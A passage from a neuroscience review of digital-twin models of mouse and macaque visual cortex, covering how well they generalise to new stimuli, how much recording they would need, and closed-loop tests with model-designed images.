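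The team then held back photographs from training according to a simple property. For example, they fitted a model to the three quarters of the photographs with the lowest contrast and tested it on the remaining quarter. They did the same with hue, saturation, brightness and colour temperature (how warm or cold the colours look). In other versions they held back the lowest quarter, or a band in the middle. As a baseline, they held back a quarter at random.

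Their models predicted each electrode's responses as a weighted sum of features from one of eight networks already trained on large image collections. When tested on the photographs with the highest values of a property, the models explained between 0.2 and 0.66 times as much variance as on the random quarter. The lowest figure came from a vision transformer tested on the most saturated photographs. The highest came from CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions, on the photographs with the highest colour temperature.

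These are ratios of squared correlations, so the losses look larger than they would on the CCnorm scale. A ratio of 0.2 means that the correlation fell to 0.45 of its former value, and a ratio of 0.66 means a fall to 0.81. The test may also exaggerate the losses a little, because photographs that are alike in one respect may produce less varied responses, which lowers any correlation. The size of the drop is still surprising, because few people would regard the most colourful quarter of a photo collection as a different kind of image.

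Madan and colleagues also looked for a way to anticipate these failures. They used the features of an image classifier to measure the distance from each test photograph to the most similar training photograph, then averaged these distances. Predictions tended to be worse when the average distance was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.45 across all the ways of dividing the photographs. Researchers could use this measure to check a new set of images before trusting a model's predictions for it, but with a correlation of that size, it would miss many failures.

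The shift was much larger in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* (Ren and Bashivan, 2024). Ren and Bashivan fitted their models to V4 recordings from three macaques viewing pictures of computer-rendered objects on random photographic backgrounds, then tested them on abstract patterns that an optimisation procedure had generated pixel by pixel. For new object pictures, predictions based on ResNet-50 features correlated above 0.6 with the responses at 85% of recording sites, and the correlation was never below 0.4. For the abstract patterns, the correlation was above 0.6 at only 38% of sites and below 0.4 at 40%.

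This test comes closest to what the safety proposal requires. Like adversarial perturbations, the abstract patterns are made by an algorithm that adjusts pixels, and they produce images that a camera would not record. If a twin is wrong about most V4 neurons on such images, its behaviour under attack is weak evidence of how the monkey would behave.

Better object recognition may not narrow the gap, even though newer networks cope much better with sketches, paintings and damaged photographs. Ren and Bashivan compared 33 networks on five recognition benchmarks: ordinary photographs, artistic renditions, sketches, photographs selected because they fool classifiers, and photographs spoiled by noise, blur or bad weather. Accuracy on these benchmarks did not reliably indicate how well a network's features predicted V4 responses, either to object pictures or to abstract patterns. There was only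 a weak trend linking accuracy on ordinary photographs to better predictions for the abstract patterns.

Training on more images did not help either. Networks trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images or 400 million captioned images predicted V4 responses less well than networks of the same design trained on about a million labelled images.

Deeper and wider networks generally did better, as did networks trained with momentum contrast, which learns from unlabelled images by matching altered copies of the same picture. Most adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 also beat the ordinary version, which is a reason to use one as the core of a V4 twin, as *Letting the neural code speak* does. But networks trained against moderate perturbations did better than those trained against very small or very large ones, and a network's measured robustness did not predict its score on the abstract patterns.

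In V1, by contrast, Cadena and colleagues found almost no gap. They showed two macaques 1,450 photographs and four artificial textures made from each. Each successive texture matched the photograph's statistics over larger regions, so the simplest looked more like noise and the most elaborate looked fairly natural. The team trained each model on one kind of image and tested it on all five. The kind used for training made little difference. A model trained only on the noise-like textures predicted responses to photographs about as well as one trained on photographs.

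This held for a model that used features from VGG-19, an image classifier, and for a model that learned its features from the recordings. The second model did worse overall when trained on only a fifth of the images. With all the images, the VGG-19 model explained 51.6% of the explainable variance and the second model explained 49.8%, compared with 45.6% for a bank of Gabor filters, the traditional description of V1.

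### Why the results differ

| Study | Animal and area | Core | Change between training and test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Mouse, V1 and higher visual areas | Learned from recordings | Natural films to photographs, stripes, dots and noise | Median CCnorm above 0.55 on drifting Gabors |
| Cadena and colleagues | Macaque, V1 | Borrowed in one model, learned in the other | Between photographs and textures | Little or no loss |
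| Ren and Bashivan | Macaque, V4 | Borrowed | Object pictures to abstract patterns | Well-predicted sites fall from 85% to 38% |
| Madan and colleagues | Macaque, mostly IT | Borrowed | Photographs with different colour, brightness or contrast | 0.2 to 0.66 of the variance explained on familiar photographs |

Part of the explanation is that the teams varied different properties of their images. Cadena and colleagues converted their images to greyscale and adjusted them to the same average brightness and contrast. This suits a study of how V1 responds to shape and texture, but it removed the differences that the IT models handled poorly. Their textures also came from the same photographs as the rest of the test. The result therefore shows that a V1 model can predict responses to new spatial patterns, but not how well it would handle new colours or contrasts.

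The cortical area probably matters too. Within the small patch that a V1 neuron responds to, films, textures and moving stripes all consist largely of edges. A few hours of film may therefore cover most of what a V1 neuron can respond to, even if the test stimuli look nothing like film to us. The combinations of features that drive neurons in V4 and IT are harder to cover, because any set of photographs contains only a small sample of them. This would explain why switching from natural film to moving dots reduces a mouse twin's accuracy less than a change of colour reduces that of an IT model.

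Borrowed cores may add to the problem. Suppose a classifier has one feature for rounded outlines and another for smooth shading, and the two usually appear together in ordinary photographs. For a neuron that responds only to rounded outlines, a readout that weights shading could then fit almost as well as one that weights outlines. The mistake would show up only on images that have one feature without the other, such as an abstract pattern of flat curved shapes.

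One of Ren and Bashivan's experiments is consistent with this. They kept the same ResNet-50 features but fitted a new readout to the abstract patterns instead of the object pictures. The new readout predicted responses to other abstract patterns better than the original readout, but barely predicted responses to the object pictures. The network's features were good enough for either kind of image on its own, but neither kind provided enough information to find weights that worked for both.

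A core learned from recordings might avoid some of these mistakes because its features are fitted to the responses of thousands of neurons. Madan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fine-tune their networks on neural data and that doing so might help. But a borrowed core can't fully explain the mistakes, because the VGG-19 model of V1, which also uses one, transferred well between photographs and textures.

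The amount of data also differs. Wang and colleagues' core learned from more than 900 minutes of film, whereas Madan and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session, with an average of about 3,000 presentations per session, including repeats. Mouse visual cortex may also be easier to model. Willeke and colleagues describe it as a relatively simple system, and Wang and colleagues' twin was as accurate in the mouse's higher visual areas as in V1, unlike the pattern across the monkey studies.

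These differences would all affect the results in the same direction, so we can't tell from the four studies which matters most. It would help to train a core on recordings from V4 or IT and test it on the same divisions of photographs that Madan and colleagues used. If the losses largely disappeared, the borrowed cores would be the cause, and better recordings could fix the problem. If the losses remained, the difficulty would lie in the later areas themselves, which are the most important areas to model for the safety proposal.

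### What the models leave out

All the scores so far measure how well a model predicts the response to a stimulus under the recording conditions. The models leave out several things that affect how cortex works outside those conditions.

Current twins leave out most of the variability between trials. In Cadena and colleagues' recordings, more than 70% of the variance was unrelated to the image. The activity of other neurons can predict some of this variation. When OmniMouse received the activity of 256 other neurons and no film, its predictions correlated at 0.29 with single responses, and adding the film raised this to 0.37. The other neurons were responding to the same film, so their activity carries some information about it. But 0.37 is higher than the 0.33 OmniMouse reached from film and behaviour in the 2023 competition, on a somewhat different set of mice. This suggests that the neurons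 also share fluctuations that the film doesn't cause.

The monkey models largely leave out feedback from other areas. Later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones, but these signals take time to arrive. Cadena and colleagues showed each image for 60 milliseconds and counted spikes from 40 to 100 milliseconds after it appeared, so the responses are, as they point out, mainly feedforward. Researchers present images rapidly so that they can show many more in a session. But if feedback helps a monkey make sense of a difficult image, a model fitted to these early responses will miss that effect.

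The mouse twins have a different limitation. The films used for them run continuously, so feedback has time to affect the recorded responses, and a twin can learn to reproduce its effects. But the core is one network shared by all the areas. It has no separate V1 that receives signals from a higher area, so researchers can't switch off the feedback in the twin to find out what it contributes.

The animals also had very little to do. Wang and colleagues state that their model covers only passive viewing, and Willeke and colleagues list as a limitation that their mice showed only spontaneous behaviour. The macaques only had to hold their gaze, regardless of what was in the pictures. So none of these models can show how responses change when an animal is searching for something or could lose a reward by making a mistake. The modulation module in Wang and colleagues' twin, which accounts for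 behaviour, improved accuracy by only a few per cent, but those mice had their heads fixed and no task. Behaviour could affect responses much more in a mouse that is using its eyes to find food.

Lima and colleagues cite work from 2022 showing that V1 neurons in freely moving mice respond to the position of the eyes and head as well as to the image. A twin trained on recordings from a mouse whose head never moves cannot learn this.

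Recordings from active animals are becoming available. *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (2026) describes an entry to Mouse vs. AI, a 2025 competition whose organisers recorded more than 19,000 neurons in V1 and higher visual areas while mice foraged in a visual task. One track scores artificial agents on how well their internal activity predicts the activity of those neurons. Another tests the agents' robustness by measuring whether they still succeed at the task in fog and under changed lighting, but it doesn't test how well anyone can predict the neurons' activity in those conditions.

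Finally, the models leave out learning. A twin's weights are fixed once training ends, so it responds to a picture the same way however many times it has processed it. Wang and colleagues found that a neuron's feature weights stayed similar across sessions, but this is limited evidence that little is lost, because the sessions took place within a short period and the mouse had no task to learn.

Deng and colleagues found weak evidence that experience affects mouse V1. Their model predicted stronger responses to photographs of people than to photographs of animals (averages of 0.361 and 0.320), and the recorded responses followed the same pattern. They suggest that laboratory mice may respond more to people because people are familiar. But their model also predicted stronger responses to darker pictures and to pictures with more contrast, and the photographs of people may have differed from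 the others in those ways.

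## How much more recording would a better twin need?

Even the best mouse twins miss around half of what a film contributes to a typical neuron's response. Longer recordings should help. To estimate how long they would need to be, Mineault and colleagues gathered results from ten published studies, plotted each model's accuracy against the total time stimuli were on the screen, and fitted one curve per brain area. Extending the curves, they estimate that models would reach a FEVE of 0.8, or 80% of the explainable variance, after about 3 hours of recording in macaque V1, 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in macaque V4.

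### The shape of the curve

Each curve has the form

FEVE = σ(a log t + c)

where t is the recording time, a sets how steeply accuracy rises, and c shifts the curve towards shorter or longer times. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is S-shaped and always lies between 0 and 1.

The formula is easier to use when written in terms of the ratio of explained to unexplained variance. This ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, when 60% of the variance is explained, and 80/20, or 4, when 80% is explained. It grows in proportion to tᵃ, so if a is 1, doubling the recording time doubles the ratio.

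Mineault and colleagues had not expected this shape, so they looked for a simple case in which they could derive it. Suppose a twin's core already supplies exactly the right features, and only one neuron's readout weights remain to be learned. With N noisy observations and M weights,

FEVE ≈ N / (N + Mv)

where v is the variance of the noise divided by the variance that the stimulus causes. If there are 100 weights and the noise variance is twice the stimulus variance, 200 observations give a FEVE of 0.5 and 800 give 0.8. Noisier recordings or a readout with more weights would need proportionally more.

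This expression is a sigmoid of log N, with a slope of exactly 1 if the logarithm is natural and 2.3 if it is base 10. The roadmap's main text never states which base it uses, but the slope it reports for the readouts of real neurons is 1.13, close to the theoretical value for natural logarithms.

### Why a wrong core caps accuracy

Real twins don't start with exactly the right features. Many V1 neurons respond equally well to a thin white line and a thin black line on a grey background. Suppose a twin's core passed on only the brightness of each pixel. Any weighted sum of pixels that goes up for the white line goes down for the black one, so no readout could match such a neuron. More recording would help estimate the best weights more precisely, but even those weights would predict the neuron's responses badly.

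Mineault and colleagues simulated this by hiding part of what drives a neuron from the model. Their results fit a modified formula:

FEVE = R²core × σ(a log t + b log R²core + c)

Here R²core is the share of explainable variance that a readout could reach with unlimited data from that neuron. If R²core is 0.7 and the sigmoid has reached 0.9, the FEVE is 0.63, and more recording can't raise it above 0.7. The extra term, b log R²core, also slows learning, because the part of the response that the core can't represent acts as additional noise. The same formula closely fits measurements published in 2021 by Lurz and colleagues, who fitted readouts for mouse V1 neurons to several fixed cores of varying quality.

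If the core learns from the recordings too, its ceiling can rise. The roadmap models this with another sigmoid:

R²core = σ(a_core log(t × n) + c_core)

where n is the number of neurons. Fitting both parts to Lurz and colleagues' data gave a slope of 1.13 for the readout and only 0.15 for the core.

This difference is enormous in practice. Going from 60% to 80% multiplies the ratio of explained to unexplained variance by 4/1.5, or 2.67, and the data must grow by 2.67 to the power 1/a:

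- for the readout, 2.67^(1/1.13) ≈ 2.4 times as much data
- for the core, 2.67^(1/0.15) ≈ 700 times as much data

Fitting a readout requires those extra hours of recording from the particular neuron it describes. The core can learn from any neuron in the area, in any animal, and its formula includes the number of neurons as well as the hours. A laboratory could therefore get 700 times the data for the core by recording 70 times as many neurons for ten times as long. This is the quantitative argument for pooling data across animals, as Wang and colleagues did for their foundation core.

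With a good shared core, the recording time needed per neuron looks manageable. Wang and colleagues' twins explained about 42% of the film-driven variation after a little under half an hour of recording from a new mouse. At the readout's slope, reaching 80% would take about 4.5 times as long, or a little over two hours. This estimate agrees with the roadmap's tentative conclusion that two or three hours per neuron should be enough once researchers have a core built from many sessions. But the estimate holds only if the core's ceiling is well above 80%, which nobody has shown.

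### How far to trust the projections

The projected 80% is well above the best result described so far, 58%, so there is little data to check the curves in that range.

The formula also assumes that accuracy will approach 1 with enough recording, though whether it will is the most important question. A sigmoid always approaches 1, so it gives a finite recording time for 80% or 99% accuracy whatever the data look like. The roadmap's own analysis of cores shows that accuracy can level off much lower, but the formula behind the projections of 3, 8 and 26 hours has no term for such a ceiling.

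*Letting the neural code speak* reports less accurate predictions for V4 than for V1. Predictions correlated above 0.4 with average responses for 52% of the recorded V4 neurons, compared with 84% of the V1 neurons. V4 neurons may need longer recordings, as projected in the roadmap, but the V4 twin's borrowed core may also have limited its accuracy, which more recording would not fix.

The points on the curves are also hard to compare. Only five of the ten studies varied the amount of training data, and the rest contribute results at whatever recording length they used. Some studies used calcium imaging and others used electrodes. Mineault and colleagues read some values off published graphs. They also counted repeats as recording time, so showing 300 one-second images 12 times counts as an hour, although a model probably learns less from the twelfth response to an image than from the response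 to a new one.

Where a study reported a correlation, they squared it to approximate FEVE, which works only if the correlation was already corrected for noise. Deng and colleagues' model of mouse V1 has a FEVE of 0.558, but squaring its uncorrected correlation with averaged responses would give only 0.36.

The core's slope is even less certain, because it comes from one dataset and a 700-fold increase is far outside that dataset's range. The formula also treats neurons and hours as interchangeable. They can't fully be, because neurons recorded together all respond to the same film, so adding another thousand doesn't show the model any new images. The roadmap acknowledges that time, neurons, animals and stimulus variety could have separate slopes.

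Finally, the estimates apply to test stimuli much like the training set, almost all of them natural images. Mineault and colleagues call this a best case. A V4 twin could reach 80% on photographs after 26 hours of recording and still do badly on the abstract patterns that Ren and Bashivan's models failed on.

### What larger datasets have shown

Since the roadmap appeared in 2024, researchers have measured scaling on much more data. The largest test in mice used OmniMouse, the Enigma Project's transformer. Willeke and colleagues trained versions of it on 8, 16, 32, 64 and 323 recording sessions and tested them all on the same seven mice. Those mice were in every training set, so the gains from adding sessions had to come mainly through the parts of the model that all mice share, which makes this a fairly direct test of pooling.

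Accuracy rose with every increase in data. For the version with 5 million shared parameters, going from 8 to 323 sessions raised the correlation with single responses from 0.25 to 0.32 when the model received the film and the neurons' earlier activity, and from 0.27 to 0.35 when it received the film and the activity of 256 other neurons.

These gains are larger than the roadmap's core slope would suggest. With 40 times the data, a slope of 0.15 would raise a core's ceiling from, say, 50% to about 64%, an improvement of just over a quarter. OmniMouse's squared correlations improved by about two thirds. The comparison is loose, because OmniMouse also used neural activity as input and a transformer may do especially badly with only eight sessions. But it suggests the figure of 700 may be too pessimistic.

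Making the model bigger helped much less. With all 323 sessions, the film and 256 other neurons, the correlation rose from 0.35 with 1 million shared parameters to 0.37 with 80 million, and was still 0.37 with 300 million. Language models, by contrast, have improved a great deal as developers made them larger. Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain* describes a model of macaque visual cortex that still predicted neurons well after researchers shrank it to a thousandth of its original size, which also suggests that size isn't the main limit.

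Willeke and colleagues conclude that their models are limited by data, but describe the gains from larger datasets as modest, since eight mice and 60,000 neurons already give high accuracy. They suspect that the stimuli are too alike. As the data grew, the advantage of larger models over smaller ones increased faster for predicting neurons from other neurons than for tasks involving the film, as one would expect if the extra sessions added new neurons but few new kinds of image. They speculate that richer data might produce sudden new abilities, as some researchers have reported in language models, but their curves show only gradual improvement.

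The experiment also has a large gap, with no models trained on between 64 and 323 sessions. *Not All Sessions Are Equal* notes that studies of pooled neural data typically lack fine-grained measurements of how accuracy grows, so it remains unclear whether every session contributes equally. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* describes a transformer trained on 2,000 hours of motor cortex recordings from more than 30 monkeys and people. Pooling improved its performance on eight tasks, but the paper concludes that scale alone seems unlikely to overcome the repetitive movements in such datasets and the differences between sensors.

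For twins with borrowed cores, the best evidence comes from Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *scaling brain models*, who compared more than 600 models on eight sets of brain recordings. They varied three things separately:

- **The network's original training on images.** More images, parameters and computing all improved predictions at first, then stopped helping on every dataset.
- **Fine-tuning on neural data.** This brought small gains. One vision transformer's average noise-corrected correlation went from 0.529 to 0.535.
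- **The data used to fit the readout.** This brought the largest gains, which grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of recorded responses and on most datasets had not levelled off.

An earlier study, *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024), also found that larger image classifiers kept getting closer to primate behaviour while their match to neurons plateaued. *Applicability of scaling laws to vision encoding models* (Matsuyama, Sasaki and Nishimoto, 2023) found that predictions of human fMRI improved with both the amount of brain data and the size of the vision model, up to 4.3 billion parameters. The later comparison also includes fMRI, and finds that increasing model size eventually stops helping there too.

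These results fit the roadmap's picture of readouts that improve quickly and cores that improve slowly. On electrode recordings from macaques, a readout that uses attention reached a noise-corrected correlation of 0.846, compared with 0.801 for an ordinary linear readout. The higher score corresponds to about 72% of the explainable variance, which is close to the 80% target. Pooling animals added almost nothing, since the same design fitted to each animal separately scored 0.844. A better readout can therefore replace some recording time, at least for images similar to those in the training set.

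### More neurons, but not more hours

Every year, neuroscientists can record more neurons at once. To measure the trend, Mineault and colleagues used a language model to search 44,000 abstracts for large recordings, checked the results by hand and combined them with two earlier databases. They estimate from 151 papers that the number of neurons recorded at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with calcium imaging. If both trends continue, they expect that by 2035 electrode recordings of 10,000 neurons will be common and imaging will reach 10 million.

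At those rates, a 700-fold increase in neurons per recording would take about 15 years with imaging and almost 50 with electrodes. Pooling sessions is much faster. The roadmap's trend in neuron counts doesn't account for signal quality, so it overstates progress in imaging, where recording more cells can mean a noisier signal from each.

The trend in how many neurons researchers can record helps the core but not the readout, which needs more hours with the same neuron. The roadmap puts the limit for a single session with Neuropixels, a widely used type of electrode probe, at three to four hours. The projected 3 hours for macaque V1 would just fit in one session. The 26 hours for V4 would take seven to nine, and a probe reinserted each day will usually pick up different neurons. Researchers would need electrodes that stay in place for weeks, or imaging that lets them find the same cells again.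 The 8 hours for mice would similarly require about eight sessions with the same cells, at about an hour per session.

Researchers could also learn more from each hour of recording by choosing better images. *High-contrast "gaudy" images improve the training of deep neural network models* (2020) reports that models learned better from images with exaggerated contrast in simulations that used units from image classifiers in place of neurons. Mineault and colleagues expect closed-loop experiments, in which a twin helps choose or design the next images shown to the animal, to reduce the recording time considerably.

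## Do images designed on a twin drive real neurons as predicted?

A closed-loop experiment saves recording time and is a harder test of a twin than held-out photographs. Researchers use the twin to design an image that should excite one neuron, show the image to the animal, and check whether the neuron responds. In mouse V1 and macaque V4, these images usually excite their target neurons strongly. Results are weaker when researchers aim for an exact response level or try to excite one neuron while keeping its neighbours' activity low.

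### From a fitted twin to a test image

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) describe a version for mouse V1 in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, and took the name from the film *Inception*. One pass around the loop has five steps:

1. Record many neurons while the animal views thousands of photographs.
2. Train a twin on those recordings.
3. Pick a neuron and search for the image with the highest predicted response, which neuroscientists call the neuron's *most exciting input* (MEI).
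4. Find the same neuron again, usually on a later day, and show the animal the MEI mixed in with comparison images.
5. Compare the measured responses with the predicted ones.

Finding the MEI is an optimisation problem. If r(x) is the twin's predicted response to an image x with P pixels, the search has to

maximise r(x), subject to (1/P) Σ xₚ = μ and √[ (1/P) Σ (xₚ − μ)² ] = C

where xₚ is the brightness of pixel p, μ is a fixed average brightness and C is a fixed contrast. The square root is the root mean square contrast, which measures how far pixels typically are from the average.

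A toy neuron that sees three pixels shows why the contrast has to be fixed. Suppose its response is twice the first pixel's difference from average grey, minus the differences of the other two. With C = 0.1, the best image makes the first pixel 0.141 brighter than grey and the others 0.071 darker, for a response of 0.42. Brightening the first pixel by 0.122 and darkening only the second by the same amount uses the same contrast but gives 0.37. If the search could double the contrast of this second image, the response would rise to 0.73, and the worse pattern would produce the larger response only because of its higher contrast.

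The toy neuron's response is a weighted sum of pixels, so the best image for it is a copy of its weights. A twin's response isn't a simple weighted sum, so researchers have to search for the best image. They start from random noise and calculate the gradient, which is how much the predicted response would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Then they adjust every pixel slightly to raise the predicted response, and repeat until the response stops rising. The twin's weights stay fixed during this search, whereas training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust them.

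On its own, this search tends to produce fine speckle that depends heavily on the starting noise. Walker and colleagues therefore blurred the image after every step, reducing the blur as the search went on. They also averaged the gradient over four networks trained from different random weights, which makes the result less likely to depend on a quirk of any one network. They matched brightness and contrast only after the search finished, so they solved the constrained problem approximately.

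### Inception loops in mouse V1

Walker and colleagues recorded more than 2,000 excitatory neurons in each of five mice. On the first day, each mouse saw 5,000 different greyscale photographs for half a second each, plus another 100 shown ten times each for testing. Overnight, the team trained a twin with a small core of three convolutional layers. They also trained a linear version, whose core could only compute weighted sums of pixels. The best image for a neuron in the linear version is its linear receptive field, a traditional description of what a V1 neuron responds to most strongly.

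The team designed MEIs for 150 neurons per mouse. To find those cells again, they compared three-dimensional scans of the tissue from different days, then checked that the matched cells responded similarly to a repeated set of photographs.

Many of the MEIs contained sharp corners, checkerboards, speckled textures and curved strokes, and looked nothing like the striped Gabor patches that textbooks would predict. The table compares the neurons' measured responses to their MEIs with their responses to other images. "Clearly" means the difference was statistically significant for that neuron.

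| Image compared with the MEI | Neurons tested | MEI stronger on average | MEI clearly stronger | Other image clearly stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear receptive field | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped to the MEI's size and position | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

In every comparison, the MEI drove most neurons more strongly than the alternative did, but its lead over the cropped photographs was clear for only about a third of them. Those photographs were also strong stimuli, because the team had used the twin to pick the best of 5,000 new ones for each neuron, and many of them resembled the MEI. The small lead therefore partly reflects the twin's ability to choose good photographs. The data in the last three rows all come from a single mouse.

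The MEIs were also specific to their targets. Each mouse saw the MEIs of all 150 neurons, and the correlation between the twin's predictions and a neuron's measured responses to the full set averaged 0.68. The twin therefore predicted fairly well both which image would excite a neuron and which would leave it quiet.

However, the tested neurons were not typical. The team excluded cells that responded unreliably or that either model predicted poorly, then chose those for which the twin most outperformed the linear model. This is a sensible way to look for preferences that the traditional description misses, but it favours the MEI in the comparison with the linear receptive field.

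The team also used each MEI as a template, predicting a neuron's response to a photograph from how closely the photograph matched the MEI. These predictions were worse than those from the linear receptive field. An MEI marks the peak of a neuron's response but reveals little about the rest of its behaviour, because the neuron can also respond to many photographs that look little like the MEI.

### Different images, similar responses

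Many neurons respond almost equally strongly to a range of different images. This tolerance, called *invariance*, matters for robust vision because an object must be recognised even when its position or lighting changes. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) extended the inception loop to measure invariance in single neurons.

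For each neuron, they designed 20 *varied exciting inputs* (VEIs), images made as different from one another as possible, pixel by pixel, while keeping each predicted response to at least 85% of the MEI's. They checked the method on simulated neurons with known properties. For simulated *complex cells*, which respond to stripes at a given angle wherever the light and dark bars fall, the method correctly produced stripes with the bars in different places.

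In real mice, many neurons had a receptive field with two parts. One part responded best to a fixed pattern, while the other responded best to a texture, even when the texture shifted position. The texture usually had finer detail than the fixed pattern. Ding and colleagues suggest that such neurons may help to find the boundaries of objects, where one texture meets another. The loop can confirm that the images designed on the twin excite these neurons, but it can't show whether the mouse uses them to find boundaries.

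The team tested the VEIs on 500 neurons in eight mice. The measured responses averaged 75% of the response to the MEI, short of the 85% that the twin had predicted. In a more detailed test on 149 neurons, each of ten VEIs appeared 20 times, and 18% of the images drew responses significantly below 85%. The other 82% did not necessarily reach that level, because neural responses are so noisy that 20 repeats will miss many real shortfalls. Ding and colleagues calculate that the typical response to a single VEI is between 64% and 73% of the response to the MEI.

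Real neurons will probably respond somewhat less than predicted when a search selects images by their predicted responses. If the twin's predictions are too high for some images and too low for others, a search for unusual images that still pass the 85% threshold will tend to select those with predictions that are too high. The same bias affects MEIs, and averaging several networks reduces it but doesn't remove it.

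Even so, the images were very effective. The researchers ran 41 million crops of natural photographs through the twin, and only 0.17% of them reached 64% of the MEI's predicted response. Control images that differed from the MEI as much as the VEIs did, but in random directions, excited the real neurons much less. The twin had therefore learned which changes to the MEI a neuron tolerates, and this is harder to predict than the single image that excites the neuron most.

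Mouse V1 receives information that distinguishes a neuron's VEIs, even though the neuron itself responds strongly to them, so its invariance isn't just a result of poor eyesight. For each neuron, the team picked two VEIs and tried to tell from the activity of the whole recorded population which one the mouse was seeing. They were right in 80% of trials for the median neuron, compared with 50% for guessing.

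Ding and colleagues also applied the method to MICrONS, the dataset that combines recordings with a wiring diagram. Neurons that received connections tended to be more invariant than the neurons that sent them. The team could not show its designed images to the MICrONS mouse, so the evidence that the method works comes from other mice.

### Pushing V4 beyond its natural range

In monkeys, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, set themselves two goals. The first was to push a recording site in V4 beyond the activity that natural images produce there. The second was to control many sites independently, so that one site becomes active while the others stay quiet. (A site is the tissue around one electrode contact, and its signal may come from more than one neuron.)

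Ren and Bashivan later reused these recordings to test V4 models. The ordinary images were 640 pictures of rendered objects, and the three macaques saw each one between 31 and 51 times, which gives much cleaner measurements than the mouse experiments. The model had a borrowed core, since its predictions came from the internal features of AlexNet, an early image classifier.

Bashivan and colleagues report that their images predictably drove the targeted sites above naturally occurring levels. They also report independent control of whole populations, even for sites with overlapping receptive fields. They call this control unprecedented but "not yet perfect", and expect more accurate models to improve it.

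Independent control is harder than exciting a single site because the model must also predict correctly that every neighbour will stay quiet. Where receptive fields overlap, any change to the image affects several sites at once. Suppose a model's prediction that a given neighbour will stay quiet is correct for 90% of images. If its errors are independent across neighbours, its predictions for 20 neighbours will all be correct for only 12% of images.

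These synthesised images were also the abstract patterns on which Ren and Bashivan's own V4 models did badly. The two results are compatible because an image can push a site to an exceptional level even if the model poorly predicts how the site's responses vary from one abstract pattern to the next. Ren and Bashivan's result also came from ResNet-50 rather than AlexNet, so part of the problem may be that patterns designed on one network expose the errors of another. Still, the success in driving V4 does not prove that models of V4 are accurate on synthetic images in general.

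In newer work on V4, *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* uses gradients on macaque twins to design *least exciting inputs* as well as MEIs. Least exciting inputs are most informative for neurons that respond in a graded way to most images, because a neuron that is silent for almost every image has no distinctive least exciting one. The twins also make it practical to screen enough images to describe a neuron's preferences in words, as *Letting the neural code speak* does.

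### Evolving images without a twin

Researchers can also find images that strongly excite a neuron without fitting any model to it. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) did this in macaque IT by using measured responses to guide the search directly.

The researchers used a network, trained on more than a million photographs, that turns a list of 4,096 numbers, the image's code, into a colour picture. Each experiment began with 40 codes for random grey textures. The monkey saw each picture for a tenth of a second while the researchers counted the neuron's spikes. A genetic algorithm then kept the ten codes whose pictures had produced the strongest responses and made 30 new ones by mixing and randomly altering codes, favouring the more successful ones. This cycle ran for up to 250 generations over one to three hours.

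In 45 of 46 experiments at IT sites in six monkeys, responses to the synthetic images rose significantly. The average rise per monkey ranged from 25 to 84 spikes per second. Responses to a fixed set of reference pictures, shown throughout, stayed roughly level or fell slightly, so the rise didn't come from neurons becoming more active overall.

The results were more mixed when the synthetic images were compared with the best reference images. The strongest responses to the two sets differed significantly in 25 of the 46 experiments, and the synthetic images evoked the stronger response in 24 of those. At one site, photographs of an animal caretaker wearing the institution's protective mask and gown evoked the strongest responses, about four spikes per second above those to the synthetic images.

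The evolved images often contained something like a face or a body, but they were not recognisable pictures of anything. The images evolved for one neuron repeatedly showed a brown shape topped by a smaller pink or brown region with dark spots. When the researchers showed that neuron 2,550 natural images, it responded best to the heads and torsos of monkeys. They also tried the method in V1, where the stripe angles in the evolved images generally matched the angles that the same sites preferred in an established test with gratings.

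Ponce and colleagues report that their evolved images excited neurons more than images optimised on network models of the same neurons. That is a shortcoming of the models of the time, but the evolution method also has an advantage over any twin, because new measurements from the neuron correct the search throughout. This needs more recording time. An evolution can take up to three hours for one site, whereas Walker and colleagues designed images for 150 neurons in a night and then tested them all in the same session.

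The generative network also limits which images can appear. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* describes this generator as flexible enough to produce many combinations of contours, spots and textures that resemble no particular object. But a search with another generator might produce a different image for the same neuron. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* therefore runs two searches at once, each with its own generator, for a single site in V1, V4 or posterior IT. The monkey sees images from both in random order, so a change in alertness or recording quality can't favour one search over the other.

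Ponce and colleagues also evolved images to raise the average response of up to 32 sites on an electrode array. In three monkeys, 61%, 93% and 99.5% of the sites became more active. One image can therefore excite many sites together, but this is far easier than the independent control that Bashivan and colleagues attempted, because an image can raise the average by containing a feature that most of the sites prefer.

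### How much a successful loop establishes

An MEI is a hard test because it lies well outside the twin's training data. A mouse twin trained on photographs has never processed an isolated patch of checkerboard on a grey background. The search also selects images with the highest predicted responses, and these predictions are especially likely to be wrong. If the twin had learned only superficial regularities, many of its MEIs should have failed to excite the real neurons.

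However, the test covers very little of image space. Ponce and colleagues calculate that a patch of just 100 by 100 black-or-white pixels allows about 10^3,010 images. An MEI tests one image, and a set of VEIs tests 20 more around a single neuron's peak. Ordinary vision rarely drives a neuron close to that peak. On Walker and colleagues' twin, only 1.6% of photographs produced more than half the response to a neuron's MEI. A twin could therefore be right about the peak and still make large errors on the other 98.4%.

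A neuron may also behave differently near its peak response. When Ponce and colleagues moved, resized and rotated images, IT neurons kept their order of preference better for natural images than for evolved ones. A neuron's apparent tolerance to such changes therefore depends partly on how strongly the test images excite it, so results from MEIs may not carry over to everyday scenes.

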